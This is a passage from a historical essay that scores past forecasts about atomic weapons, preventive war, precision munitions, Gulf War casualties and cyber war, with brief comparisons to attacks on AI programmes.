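The first row needs some interpretation. The Franck committee wrote that other nations would need three or four years to "overcome our present head start" and eight to ten to draw even. This seems to mean they might build a first bomb by 1949 and match the United States in the mid-1950s. Others who knew the project well agreed on the shorter period. Bush and the chemist James Conant had told Stimson in September 1944 that another country could catch up in three or four years. Walter Carpenter, president of DuPont, which had built the American plutonium plant, said in June 1945 that the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years to build a similar one.

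The figure of 20 years comes from General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. The Jackson Free Press, a Mississippi newspaper, contrasts it with the five years that American scientists expected. Groves, an engineer, thought mainly about how hard it was to produce the bomb material. In November 1945 he told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy that other countries could catch up in basic science in about two years, but that problems with the separation plants had often brought his own project close to failure. When a senator asked whether a country could use forced labour, he answered that unwilling workers could sabotage such delicate processes undetected. The Soviet project did use prisoners, mostly for mining and construction, while scientists and engineers ran the plants.

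Part of Groves's testimony suggested a much earlier date. He said he could build a bomb again from nothing in about two years with full authority and no interference, but that interference might make it take five to ten. Stalin could give his managers all the authority they wanted, and Soviet spies supplied much of the knowledge. Groves had reported in his April 1945 memorandum that the Russians had been trying to learn about the project since early 1943. But he also wrote that uranium was "not a widespread element in recoverable amounts", and he chaired the Anglo-American trust that was buying up the ore. His long estimate makes sense only if one assumes the Soviet Union would run short of uranium or competent industry.

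The CIA made a smaller version of the same mistake. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) explains that the agency's analysts relied on prewar geological surveys, which showed little high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, and believed that export controls were working. But Soviet miners were using lower-grade ore from the Urals, which was good enough.

The analysts also had contrary evidence. From late 1946, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The United States made between three and five tons of calcium a year. Wartime aerial photographs supported the source's figures. In June 1947 the analysts concluded that the calcium seemed to be meant for two large reactors.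 They then decided that a project of this size was impossible because the Soviet Union did not have enough uranium, instead of concluding that their estimate of its uranium supply was wrong.

Steury also blames the analysts' use of American experience as a timetable, which seems to me less of a problem than he suggests. The United States had started its first reactor in December 1942 and tested a bomb 31 months later. The analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had at best reached the reactor stage by June 1947, and adding 31 months gave January 1950, which they called the "absolute lower limit". The first Soviet reactor had in fact started in December 1946, and adding 31 months to that date gives July 1949, a month before the Soviet test. The American timetable was almost exactly right, but the analysts started counting six months late and then moved the likely date to 1953 because of their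 belief about uranium.

Further analysis did not make the estimates more accurate. The October 1946 estimate had given a range of 1950 to 1953, and later reports moved towards 1953. In July 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent Truman the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948). It said that earlier estimates of Soviet uranium had been too low, but in response it raised only the number of bombs expected by 1955, to no more than 20 or 50 depending on when the first one came. Later estimates put the true number at about 200. The CIA repeated the mid-1953 date five days before the first Soviet test. According to the National Security Archive, its analysts did so again in September, three days before Truman announced that the test had taken place.

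Weak organisation made the problem worse. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) describes how the United States dismantled much of its wartime intelligence system and rebuilt it slowly, because its leaders assumed they had years to spare. That assumption thus reduced the effort that might have corrected it. The wartime system had done much better. In 1944 it established that Germany would not have a bomb in time to affect the war, although many American scientists believed the Germans were ahead.

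That episode also weakens the scientists' record, because they had raised a false alarm about Germany before they were right about the Soviet Union. They may simply have expected every rival to move quickly. Their fear of Germany was still a good reason to start work in 1940.

### What separated the good forecasts from the bad

The idea that outsiders forecast better than insiders fits the cases of Leahy, Groves, Frisch, Peierls and Viner, but not those of Bush and Carpenter, who were about as far inside the American project as anyone could be and both gave realistic dates for the Soviet bomb. It also doesn't fit the Franck scientists, who made most of their mistakes in military strategy, where they were outsiders.

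Technical knowledge was more useful for predicting whether the bomb would work. By 1945 most physicists who had studied the problem closely expected it to, while Leahy relied on a different kind of expertise. But technical knowledge was not enough to predict when the Soviets would have a bomb. The CIA's analysts were nuclear physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project, and few people knew more than Groves about making the material. Steury suggests that the analysts' scientific training may even have hurt them, because they trusted geological data more than reports from a spy. To foresee the bomb's strategic effects, Brodie and Viner needed only a rough idea of its power, which anyone could get from the newspapers and the government's published account of the project.

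Institutional interest is the weakest guide of the three. Groves had a motive to believe the monopoly would last, since that would justify his policies of secrecy and buying ore. But the scientists who wanted international control also had a motive to say it would be short, and they were right. The CIA's analysts had little to gain from predicting a late date for the first Soviet test, and their office was abolished partly because it failed to predict the test.

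Technical knowledge therefore best distinguishes the good forecasts from the bad, but mainly on whether the weapon was possible. The better strategic forecasts came from people who, whatever their training, asked how the enemy would respond, as Frisch and Peierls did in 1940 and Brodie and Viner did after Hiroshima. Groves and the CIA assessed the obstacles Stalin faced more carefully than they considered how hard he would try to overcome them. This explanation is plausible but untested, since it rests on only about a dozen forecasters, chosen partly because they are famous.

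While the CIA's analysts were misjudging the Soviet bomb, they consistently told Washington that Soviet moves, however menacing, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. Steury thinks later research has vindicated that judgement. The same office then failed to foresee the Korean War, which began in June 1950 when North Korea, which had no atomic bombs, invaded the South.

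## Predictions that nuclear weapons would bring war

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell was among the first laymen to understand the atomic bomb. Soon after Hiroshima, Russell (1945) explained the structure of the atom to general readers in *The Bomb and Civilization*, and the same year he anticipated the hydrogen bomb. He also concluded that the bomb would lead to a ruinous war unless the West forced the Soviet Union to accept international control of it.

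### Russell's ultimatum

Russell wanted a world government with an armed force that no state could resist, and he saw the Soviet Union as the main obstacle. He proposed that willing countries form an alliance, invite the Soviet Union to join if it accepted international control of atomic energy, and threaten war if it refused. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, traces this idea through more than a dozen public statements between 1945 and 1948. For most of that time Russell expected the threat to work. In December 1947 he told an audience in London that he was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce".

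The plan had a time limit because its threat depended on the American nuclear monopoly. Russell thought that if war came in the next year or two, it might be short enough to avoid utter ruin. If it came after the Soviet Union had a store of bombs, he expected Soviet troops to occupy western Europe and American troops to occupy Britain. America would then bomb the Continent while the Soviet Union bombed Britain, according to the New Zealand news agency N.Z.P.A.'s report of a speech he gave in Amsterdam in 1947.

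Russell grew less hopeful in 1948, after a Communist coup in Czechoslovakia. In March he offered no opinion on whether Moscow would back down. In a May letter quoted in the Russell Archives' *Record Detail for 85852*, he told an American correspondent, Walter Marseille, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war", and added that war would still be worthwhile. In November he told an audience at Westminster School in London that unless Soviet policy changed, there would be war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, a far worse war afterwards, or submission.

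The West never issued the ultimatum, so we can't know whether Stalin would have yielded. But the Soviet Union tested its bomb in 1949, and none of Russell's three possibilities followed. Perkins points out that Russell had underestimated a fourth possibility, peaceful coexistence. Russell also overrated the early bomb. The Harmon committee did not expect the bomb alone to force a Soviet surrender.

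Scholars still disagree about whether Russell advocated preventive war. Perkins calls his policy a conditional form of it. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, calls it a threat intended to prevent war. Later memories of what Russell said are unreliable, including his own. In his autobiography, he wrote that in 1948 he had thought Moscow very likely to yield, which was his view in 1945–47 but the opposite of what he told Marseille. Nigel Lawson, a future Chancellor of the Exchequer who heard the Westminster talk as a schoolboy, remembered a call for a nuclear attack but forgot that it was conditional. Anyone scoring old forecasts therefore needs what was written at the time.

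In 1947 George Kennan, an American diplomat who had served in Moscow, argued that the Soviet leaders felt no pressure to hurry because they believed communism was bound to win eventually. He recommended patient containment and warned that open threats could make it impossible for a proud government to back down. Blitz considers Russell's failure to answer this argument a weakness in his case. Kennan's account fits the next four decades better than Russell's, and it drew more on knowledge of Russia than on knowledge of the bomb.

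### Von Neumann's argument for striking early

The Hungarian-born mathematician John von Neumann understood the bomb far better than either of them. He had developed the idea of implosion, in which explosives squeeze a core of plutonium until it detonates, and had helped found game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), his obituary in *Life* magazine, reports that after the war he urged the United States to build more powerful atomic weapons and use them before the Soviet Union had any. He thought world government was inevitable but could not come while Soviet communism dominated half the globe. "With the Russians it is not a question of whether but when," he said.

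Blair also attributes a 1950 remark to von Neumann: "If you say today at 5 o'clock, I say why not 1 o'clock?" Later books repeat it, but Blitz's notes trace it to Blair's obituary of him. Blair's general account of von Neumann's views is more useful than the joke.

Von Neumann's prediction of war had no date, but it failed when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 without having fought the United States. His case for attacking early depended heavily on how certain he was that war would come. Suppose that a war in 1950 would have killed 20 million people and a war in 1970 would have killed 200 million. If the later war was certain, an early attack would have saved 180 million lives. If the later war had a 5% chance, waiting would have killed 10 million people on average, half as many as attacking. Von Neumann could not get that probability from game theory, so he relied on his view of Soviet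 politics. He also knew a lot of history, and his wife was sure he had memorised a 21-volume Cambridge set, but neither game theory nor history made him doubt that war was coming.

### Snow, Szilard and Kennedy

C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a scientist and spent 20 years as an official, told American scientists in 1960 that the arms race would accelerate if governments failed to agree to stop nuclear tests. In that case, he said in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, China and several other states would have nuclear bombs within six years. "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off," he said, and he called this a certainty.

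No nuclear weapon exploded between Snow's prediction and the end of 1970, except in tests. Snow was right that China would get nuclear weapons, which it first tested in 1964, but wrong that several other states would. He could have argued that his condition had not been met, because in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But they went on testing underground and the world's stockpile grew, so much of the arms race he feared did take place.

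He based his prediction on statistics. If enough states have enough weapons, he argued, accident, folly or madness will eventually set some of them off. That is true if the risk never falls to zero, but it doesn't tell us when. Let *p* be the chance that a given weapon goes off in a given year, *N* the number of weapons and *t* the number of years. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one explosion is

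1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

With 30,000 weapons, about the world total in the early 1960s, the chance over ten years is more than 99% if *p* is one in 60,000 and 3% if *p* is one in ten million. Snow could estimate the number of weapons but had no good way to estimate *p*, which engineers were trying to lower by adding locks and other safety devices.

Leo Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, was more cautious about the odds but vaguer about the outcome. In 1947 he wrote to the US Attorney General that if the present trend continued for six months, events would "more likely than not" be out of the American and Soviet governments' control. The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948, but the two countries did not fight. Szilard never defined what losing control would look like, so he could have said that they had been lucky.

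President Kennedy made his best-known forecast, about the number of nuclear powers, in March 1963, when talks on a test ban were close to deadlock. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) said he was haunted by the feeling that "unless we are successful" there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought 15, 20 or 25 were possible at some point in the 1970s. He reasoned that a country might need only 10 or 15 tests to develop a weapon two or three times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima, and that there had been more war than peace in history.

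Only five countries had tested a bomb by 1970, though Israel had probably built one in secret. India tested a device in 1974, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. But Kennedy was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, and the 1963 treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 followed. Retellings tend to omit this condition. Gard (2012), in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, replaces Kennedy's words "unless we are successful" with an ellipsis. The treaties explain only part of the gap between his warning and the outcome. West Germany, Japan and Sweden could all have built bombs, but each had other reasons not to, including American protection for the first two.

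### Why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union

Von Neumann's interest in an early war was unusual among scientists, but many American officers shared it. In 1950 Major General Orvil Anderson was giving three- or four-hour lectures at the Air War College on whether to launch an atomic attack on the Soviet Union, according to Time's *The Five Nests*. He told a reporter that he didn't advocate preventive war, only "the shedding of illusions", because he believed the country was already at war. The Air Force suspended him. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews had spoken publicly that August in favour of a war to compel peace, and the government disowned his speech.

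The historian Gian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because attacking first went against an American ideal. His definition of preventive war includes striking an enemy who appears to threaten an air attack, so some of the plans he describes were for pre-emption, an attack on an enemy who is about to strike.

Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) is the fullest study of the debate over preventive war between 1949 and 1954. The asset was America's nuclear lead, which was bound to lose value as the Soviet arsenal grew. Trachtenberg shows that officers, officials and politicians took preventive war much more seriously than later accounts suggested. He also argues that the changing balance affected policy even though no such war took place. American leaders were cautious early in the Korean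 War, when they felt the country was weak, and more willing to threaten escalation by 1953, after it had rearmed.

The argument for acting early, according to Time's *Background For War* (1950), was that America's effective lead would probably never be greater, because extra bombs would eventually count for little, as Brodie had argued. But the Soviet Union already had an unknown number of bombs, and its army could threaten western Europe.

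Truman's advisers rejected preventive war in April 1950 in NSC 68, the report that called for massive rearmament. The report, drafted by a State Department team under Paul Nitze, said that a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" and that many people, especially in western Europe, would doubt that the war was just. Nitze's team also did not expect an atomic attack alone to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from dominating most of Eurasia. Even after a victory, the United States would still face the problem of building a stable world. Because the report objected on both moral and military grounds, we can't tell whether the moral objections would have been enough if the war had looked easy.

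That question became more pressing under President Eisenhower, who had far more bombs. In 1953 he asked privately whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the most favourable moment. That year he also had his staff delete a policy paper's ban on aggressive action against Soviet territory. But historians generally agree that he rejected preventive war, and his government formally did so in 1954. By then American bombers could have devastated the Soviet Union, but Soviet bombers could have reached America's allies and perhaps some American cities. The United States had the strongest reason to attack earlier, when it had too few bombs to win quickly.

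### Why it did not attack China

China had no nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, so the United States did not have to fear Chinese nuclear retaliation. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) gives the most detailed account of what the US government considered. Kennedy and his advisers discussed bombing Chinese nuclear sites and using covert paramilitary forces against them (National Security Archive, 2001), and American officials discussed preventive action with senior visitors from Taiwan. In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested.

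Historians disagree about how serious Kennedy was. Burr and Richelson think the instruction shows that he wanted to explore joint action, by military means if necessary, whereas Lawrence Freedman thinks he had nothing specific in mind and was not pressing for a strike. Kennedy was worried, though. In January 1963 his national security adviser had told the director of the CIA that Cuba and China's nuclear programme were the two issues most on the President's mind.

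A much calmer State Department study found that the United States would remain vastly stronger and could still respond to aggression in Asia, even if China acquired intercontinental missiles. It judged that the most likely problems were low-level border wars and revolutionary movements with Chinese support, much like the problems Washington already had. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes its recommendation that "present policies require no change" and reports that Secretary of State Dean Rusk received it favourably. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, although they remained willing to discuss joint action with Moscow. China tested its bomb the following month.

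The title of The Diplomat's article goes too far, since we don't know that Johnson would have attacked without the study. An air strike might have missed hidden facilities, delayed the programme by only a few years, or led to a larger war in Asia, and these risks were good reasons for restraint even without the study. The study's forecast has held up well, though. China fought border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969 and invaded Vietnam in 1979, but it has never used a nuclear weapon in war. The study was based on Chinese interests and the balance of forces, the kind of evidence that critics of security specialists consider inadequate.

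### Attacks on weaker states

Governments have been more willing to attack nuclear programmes when the target was weaker and had no bomb.

| Target | Attack | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, June 1981 | Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. | Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not retaliate. It expanded a secret weapons programme. |
| Syria, September 2007 | Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor in the eastern desert. | Syria denied that the building was a reactor and did not retaliate. |
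| Iran, June 2025 | Israel, later joined by the United States, bombed nuclear sites. | Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire followed after 12 days, but the United States and Iran were in open conflict again in 2026. |

Russia and China did not go to war over any of these attacks. The Iranian case shows that even a state without nuclear weapons can do considerable damage in return, and that one attack may not be enough. It also fits the logic of preventive war better than the Soviet case does, because the attackers expected to survive any Iranian retaliation.

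In a 2010 study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (who later wrote about AGI for RAND) examined attacks on nuclear programmes from 1941 to 2000. They also counted cases in which a government seriously considered an attack, so their data include some in which it decided not to go ahead. Governments were more likely to attack, or consider it, when the two countries had fought before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two countries' foreign-policy interests diverged. Many of the attacks, such as Iraq's raids on an unfinished Iranian reactor in the 1980s, came during wars already under way.

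Fuhrmann and Kreps studied only programmes in states without nuclear weapons. Their findings make it plausible that fear and hostility could lead a government to attack an AI programme in a weak country. They are much weaker evidence about whether the United States and China would attack each other, since both can retaliate with nuclear weapons. The closest precedent is the Soviet Union after 1949, which the United States never attacked.

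### Whether peace was luck

Russell or Snow could reply that the danger was real and the world was lucky. The best evidence is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Kennedy later put the odds of war between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. American planners were preparing to invade Cuba without knowing that Soviet troops there had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons. On 27 October, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that was out of contact with Moscow and carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it.

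Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) uncovered many less famous incidents. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a faulty connection triggered the order to take off instead. Pilots of nuclear-armed fighters believed war had started and were heading for the runway when an officer drove out and signalled them to stop. Sagan argues that safeguards can cause accidents, because each one makes the system more complicated and gives people a reason to be less careful.

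These incidents show that the risk was well above zero, but not how high it was. If there were ten serious incidents, the combined risk of war was about 10% if each had a 1% chance of causing one, and about 65% if each had a 10% chance. The fighters in Wisconsin carried weapons for shooting down bombers, so several more things would have had to go wrong before anyone attacked the Soviet Union. Kennedy's odds were only a personal judgement, and he was one of the people working to lower them. He and Khrushchev both wanted a way out, and Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey to secure one. Both men chose to be cautious, though it may have been luck that both countries had leaders who would.

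### How much peace counts against a forecast

Someone who gives war a 20% chance gives peace an 80% chance, so peace alone can't refute the forecast. A second forecaster who gives war a 1% chance gives peace a 99% chance, so a peaceful outcome favours the second forecaster by only about five to four. If the first had instead forecast a 99% chance of war, peace would favour the second by 99 to one. Someone who had thought the two equally credible beforehand should then give the first only a 1% chance of having been right.

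Snow's certainty therefore looks misplaced, unless the 1963 treaty counts as an excuse. So does von Neumann's "not whether but when". Kennedy's "possibility" holds up, but mainly because he claimed so little.

A longer period is a harder test. If the risk of war were the same in every decade and each decade were independent, the eight decades since 1945 would look like this:

| Risk of war per decade | Chance of one peaceful decade | Chance of eight in a row |
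|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 66% |
| 20% | 80% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.4% |

Eight peaceful decades are about four times as likely if the risk of war is 5% per decade as they are if it is 20%, which is substantial but not overwhelming evidence for the lower figure. This comparison also assumes a constant risk, which is unrealistic because October 1962 was far more dangerous than most months. A forecaster who expects a new technology to raise the risk can fairly say that earlier decades are not a test of her prediction.

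Whether the great powers have stayed at peace since 1945 also depends on which states count as great powers. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from late 1950 to 1953, and hundreds of thousands of soldiers died. If China was already a great power, this was a great-power war, and the last column doesn't apply.

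## Precision weapons and cyber attack since the 1970s

By the 1970s the Soviet Union could answer any American nuclear attack in kind, which made NATO's threat to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet tank army in Germany less credible. American planners settled on conventional weapons that rarely miss as another way to stop the tanks. Specialists inside the American and Soviet military establishments soon realised that such weapons might transform war, and RAND researchers wrote about cyber war as early as 1993. Both cases count against the view that specialists don't see new technology coming, but these specialists were not good at predicting its effects.

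### How the parts work together

Engineers measure a bomb's accuracy by its *circular error probable*, *C*, the radius within which half the bombs land. If a bomb has to land within a distance *r* of the target to destroy it, its chance of doing so is roughly

1 − 0.5^((r/C)²)

Suppose *r* is 10 metres. An unguided bomb with a *C* of 100 metres succeeds 0.7% of the time, and a commander would need more than 330 for a 90% chance of destroying the target. A guided bomb with a *C* of 5 metres succeeds 94% of the time. In May 1972 American aircraft used laser-guided bombs to bring down North Vietnam's Thanh Hoa bridge, which had survived hundreds of earlier sorties.

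But sensors must first find the target, communications must carry its position to a commander who assigns a weapon, and the munition must arrive before the target moves. If the sensors find 80% of targets and the message arrives in time for half of those, the 94% bomb destroys only 38% of all targets. A perfect bomb would raise that to 40%, while a network that delivered 90% of messages in time would raise it to 68%. Most of the gain comes from connecting sensors, commanders and weapons, and an enemy can reduce it by hiding, jamming the signals or setting out decoys.

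### From Washington to Moscow and back

Harold Brown, who became Secretary of Defense in 1977, and his research chief William Perry funded stealth aircraft, guided missiles and airborne radar. One programme, Assault Breaker, was meant to track tank columns far behind the front and scatter guided bomblets over them.

The Soviet General Staff took this very seriously. Its chief, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, consistently predicted what an American general called the "third revolution" in Soviet military affairs, according to *Marshal Ogarkov On Modern War* (FitzGerald, 1986), a review of his writings from 1977 to 1985. In May 1984, four months before he lost his post, he told the Soviet army's newspaper that new conventional weapons would become at least ten times as destructive and approach weapons of mass destruction in their effects.

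The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compares American forces with those of rivals, had noticed Soviet writings of this kind by the late 1970s. The United States was laying the groundwork for the revolution at the time, while the Soviet military was writing that a period of major change had begun, according to the foreword to the office's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (1992). CSBA's *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* explains that Andrew Krepinevich wrote the 1992 study to explore whether the Soviet theorists were right that precision munitions, wide-area sensors and computerised command would together change the conduct of war.

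Ogarkov's warnings are also a small test of the argument about preventive war. The Soviet Union's most senior soldier said publicly that a technology shock was coming, and his country was badly placed to keep up with the United States in computers, but it did not attack. Its nuclear arsenal still protected it whatever happened to its tanks, which is the point Fearon makes about AGI.

### The Gulf War as a scored forecast

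Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and over the next six months analysts estimated how many casualties there would be in a war to drive the Iraqi army out. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) and The Seattle Times' *Prophets And Losses* (1991) record the main estimates.

| Who | Forecast | US deaths expected |
|---|---|---|
| Medical staff of US Central Command, December 1990 | 20,000 casualties | 7,000 |
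| Joshua Epstein, Brookings Institution, December 1990 | 3,344 to 16,059 casualties; ground war of 15 to 21 days | 1,049 to 4,136 |
| Trevor Dupuy, retired colonel and military historian | Up to 15,000 casualties | At least 1,300 |
| Barry Posen, MIT, November 1990 | 4,000 to 10,000 casualties; ground war of about 20 days | 1,000 in the milder case |
| John Mearsheimer, University of Chicago, January and February 1991 | Victory within about a week | Fewer than 1,000 |
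| Outcome | Ground war of 100 hours | 148 in battle |

Including accidents, just under 400 Americans died, according to Brookings' *Counting Casualties*. Epstein's best case was thus about seven times too high, and the medical staff's figure 47 times. In September, *U.S. News & World Report* had reported an official estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 dead and wounded. That figure probably assumed a frontal attack by a single army corps, which commanders later replaced with a larger flanking attack. But even in mid-February, with the new plan in place, the Army's personnel command expected 20,000 casualties in the first five days. Anderson's *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* attributes similar errors by Third Army's planners to the doctrine of the period and finds Dupuy's historical method far more accurate, though still far off.

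Posen used casualty rates from Normandy in 1944 and from Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973 as a rough baseline. AI-focused analysts complain about this kind of reasoning from past wars, and here it did fail, but by making the war he was assessing look more dangerous than it was. Someone who underrates a new weapon can overestimate or underestimate the danger of a war, depending on which side has the weapon.

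Not every public forecast was honest. Edward Luttwak, a strategist who had told the Senate that a ground invasion would kill thousands of Americans, admitted afterwards that he had wanted the military to rely on air power. "As an advocate," he told The Seattle Times, "you only make forecasts when they are conducive to your advocacy." Epstein defended his model by saying that the Iraqis had not resisted and that the kind of war it described had therefore not taken place.

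Mearsheimer deserves most of the credit he claimed, but his casualty forecast was only an upper limit, and he was partly wrong about how the war would go. In *Will Iraq Fight or Fold Its Tent?* (Mearsheimer 1991), published two weeks before the ground attack, he compared the two armies' tanks, artillery, aircraft and training, and judged the Iraqis inept at mobile warfare. He expected American forces to break through on a 20-mile stretch of the Saudi–Kuwaiti border and avoid the Iraqi reserves, and he thought the elite Republican Guard would probably stay out of the fight. Instead, the main attack came around the western flank, and its hardest battles were against the Guard.

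### Why so few Americans died

Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, argues that neither of the usual explanations, American technology and Iraqi weakness, is enough to account for the Coalition's low losses in the 1991 Gulf War. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived six weeks of bombing, and by his most cautious count at least 600 of them fought back, which is more tanks than the German army had in Normandy in July 1944. This undermines Epstein's excuse. Technology alone does not explain the result either, because the Marines attacked with tanks designed in the 1960s and lost fewer of them than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with the newest American tank almost always lost to highly trained opponents simulating the T-72, Iraq's best tank. Superior skill was not new either. The Israelis were far better soldiers than their opponents in 1967, yet they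 lost men at more than ten times the Coalition's rate.

Biddle argues that the new weapons let skilled attackers punish mistakes far more severely than before. At 73 Easting, a map line in the Iraqi desert, three American cavalry troops wiped out a Republican Guard brigade on 26 February and lost one vehicle to Iraqi fire. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, and the sand marked their positions without stopping American fire. Their forward posts also gave no warning, so many crews were probably outside their tanks, sheltering from what they took for an air raid. Thermal sights, which detect heat, let the Americans see the Iraqis through a sandstorm that blinded the Iraqi gunners.

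Army and government researchers had built a computer simulation of the battle, which let Biddle compare versions in which one or more of these conditions changed. The American force had 68 armoured vehicles.

| Change from the real battle | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis get warning | About 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly | 5 |
| Iraqis do both | Almost 50 |
| Americans lack thermal sights | 16 |
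| Americans lack thermal sights, and Iraqis get warning | 39 |
| Americans lack thermal sights and control of the air | 40 |
| Americans arrive strung out | More than 25 |

Each factor's effect depended on the others. When the simulated Iraqis stayed behind their sand piles, warning didn't help them against Americans with thermal sights, but it led to the loss of another 23 American vehicles when the Americans lacked the sights. When the Iraqis were properly dug in, warning raised American losses from 5 vehicles to almost 50, even with the sights. Biddle infers that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but changes much less when two skilled armies meet. If so, it would matter less in a war between great powers than it did in Kuwait.

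Critics replied in 1997. Daryl Press argued that superior skill and superior technology were each sufficient for a rout, citing the fighting at Burqan, where lightly equipped Marines repelled an Iraqi counterattack, and at Wadi al-Batin, where he thought American armour was nearly invulnerable. Thomas Keaney stressed air power, while Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts stressed the Americans' better picture of the battlefield. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, Biddle (1997) points out that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which is easier than attacking, and that the Iraqis destroyed four American tanks at Wadi al-Batin. He also says that Press explains a one-sided victory, while he himself is explaining a record-low loss rate, so both could be right.

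In *The Perfect Enemy* (1995), the political scientist John Mueller explained Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War mainly by its troops' poor morale, although in January 1991 he had warned that the Iraqis might fight house to house in Kuwait City. Poor morale explains why conscripts at the border surrendered in large numbers, but not why the Republican Guard counterattacked at 73 Easting.

Biddle acknowledges that his simulation is limited because it gives both sides American-level skill except where the researchers build in a mistake. The simulated Iraqis who destroy almost 50 vehicles are therefore first-class troops with Iraqi equipment, and a slightly better Iraqi army might still have lost badly. One simulated battle is also weak evidence for a general theory of war.

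### The promised revolution

American commanders presented the Gulf War as a preview of future wars, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Less than Splendid Little War*. Pentagon leaders soon accepted that a *revolution in military affairs* was under way, as Issues in Science and Technology's *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs* recounts. The phrase means a change in how armed forces organise, equip themselves and fight, on the scale of the tank offensives, aircraft carriers and atomic bombs of the Second World War. Its advocates noted that computing power doubled every 18 to 24 months and argued that other military technologies were starting to improve about as quickly. Some expected light vehicles travelling at up to 200 km/h to replace tanks, or sensors to make the oceans transparent. The advocates wanted to pay for the change by keeping fewer forces overseas.

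Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings doubted this, and in 2000 he published forecasts for 29 military technologies up to 2020. He expected revolutionary progress in two (computer hardware and software), high progress in eight and moderate progress in 19. He defined "revolutionary" progress as letting armed forces do important things they previously could not even attempt. In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, O'Hanlon (2018) grades his own forecasts and finds his caution generally justified. Precision weapons, stealth and satellites improved, but mostly incrementally. Tanks and ships did not become obsolete, and submarines remained hard to find.

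O'Hanlon's table shows a weaker record than his summary suggests. He left 19 of his 29 ratings unchanged but revised all eight predictions of high progress, lowering seven to moderate and raising one, robotics, to revolutionary. He also raised radar and missiles from moderate to high. A forecaster who rated everything "moderate" would have matched 24 of his final grades, compared with O'Hanlon's 19, but would have missed all three revolutions, two of which O'Hanlon predicted. He expected two revolutions and counted three, so by his own grading he did not greatly underrate how common they were. His biggest regret was leaving out the new weaknesses that better computers had created for hackers to exploit, which he thinks may be the most consequential development of the period.

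Before the next Iraq war, Brookings' *Overthrowing Saddam* took account of the mistaken forecasts of 1991 and gave a range of about 100 to 5,000 American deaths. About 140 Americans had died when President Bush declared major combat over in May 2003, and nearly 4,500 had died by the time American troops left in 2011. Precision weapons helped destroy the Iraqi army in weeks, but were much less useful against insurgents who lived among civilians.

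### Predictions of cyber war

In their 1993 article "Cyberwar Is Coming!", John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt thought cyberwar might be to the 21st century what blitzkrieg had been to the 20th. They used the term "cyberwar" more broadly than most people do now, to mean a struggle in which each army tries to know as much as possible about the enemy while keeping the enemy ignorant. One of their examples was the Mongols, whose riders carried news faster than their opponents could.

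Others feared a sudden attack on civilian life. In October 2012, Secretary of Defense Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in which hackers might derail trains, contaminate water supplies and shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. According to *Impact of the RMA on Russian Military Affairs*, some Russian experts compared the effects of information weapons to those of weapons of mass destruction. Ogarkov had made a similar comparison for precision weapons.

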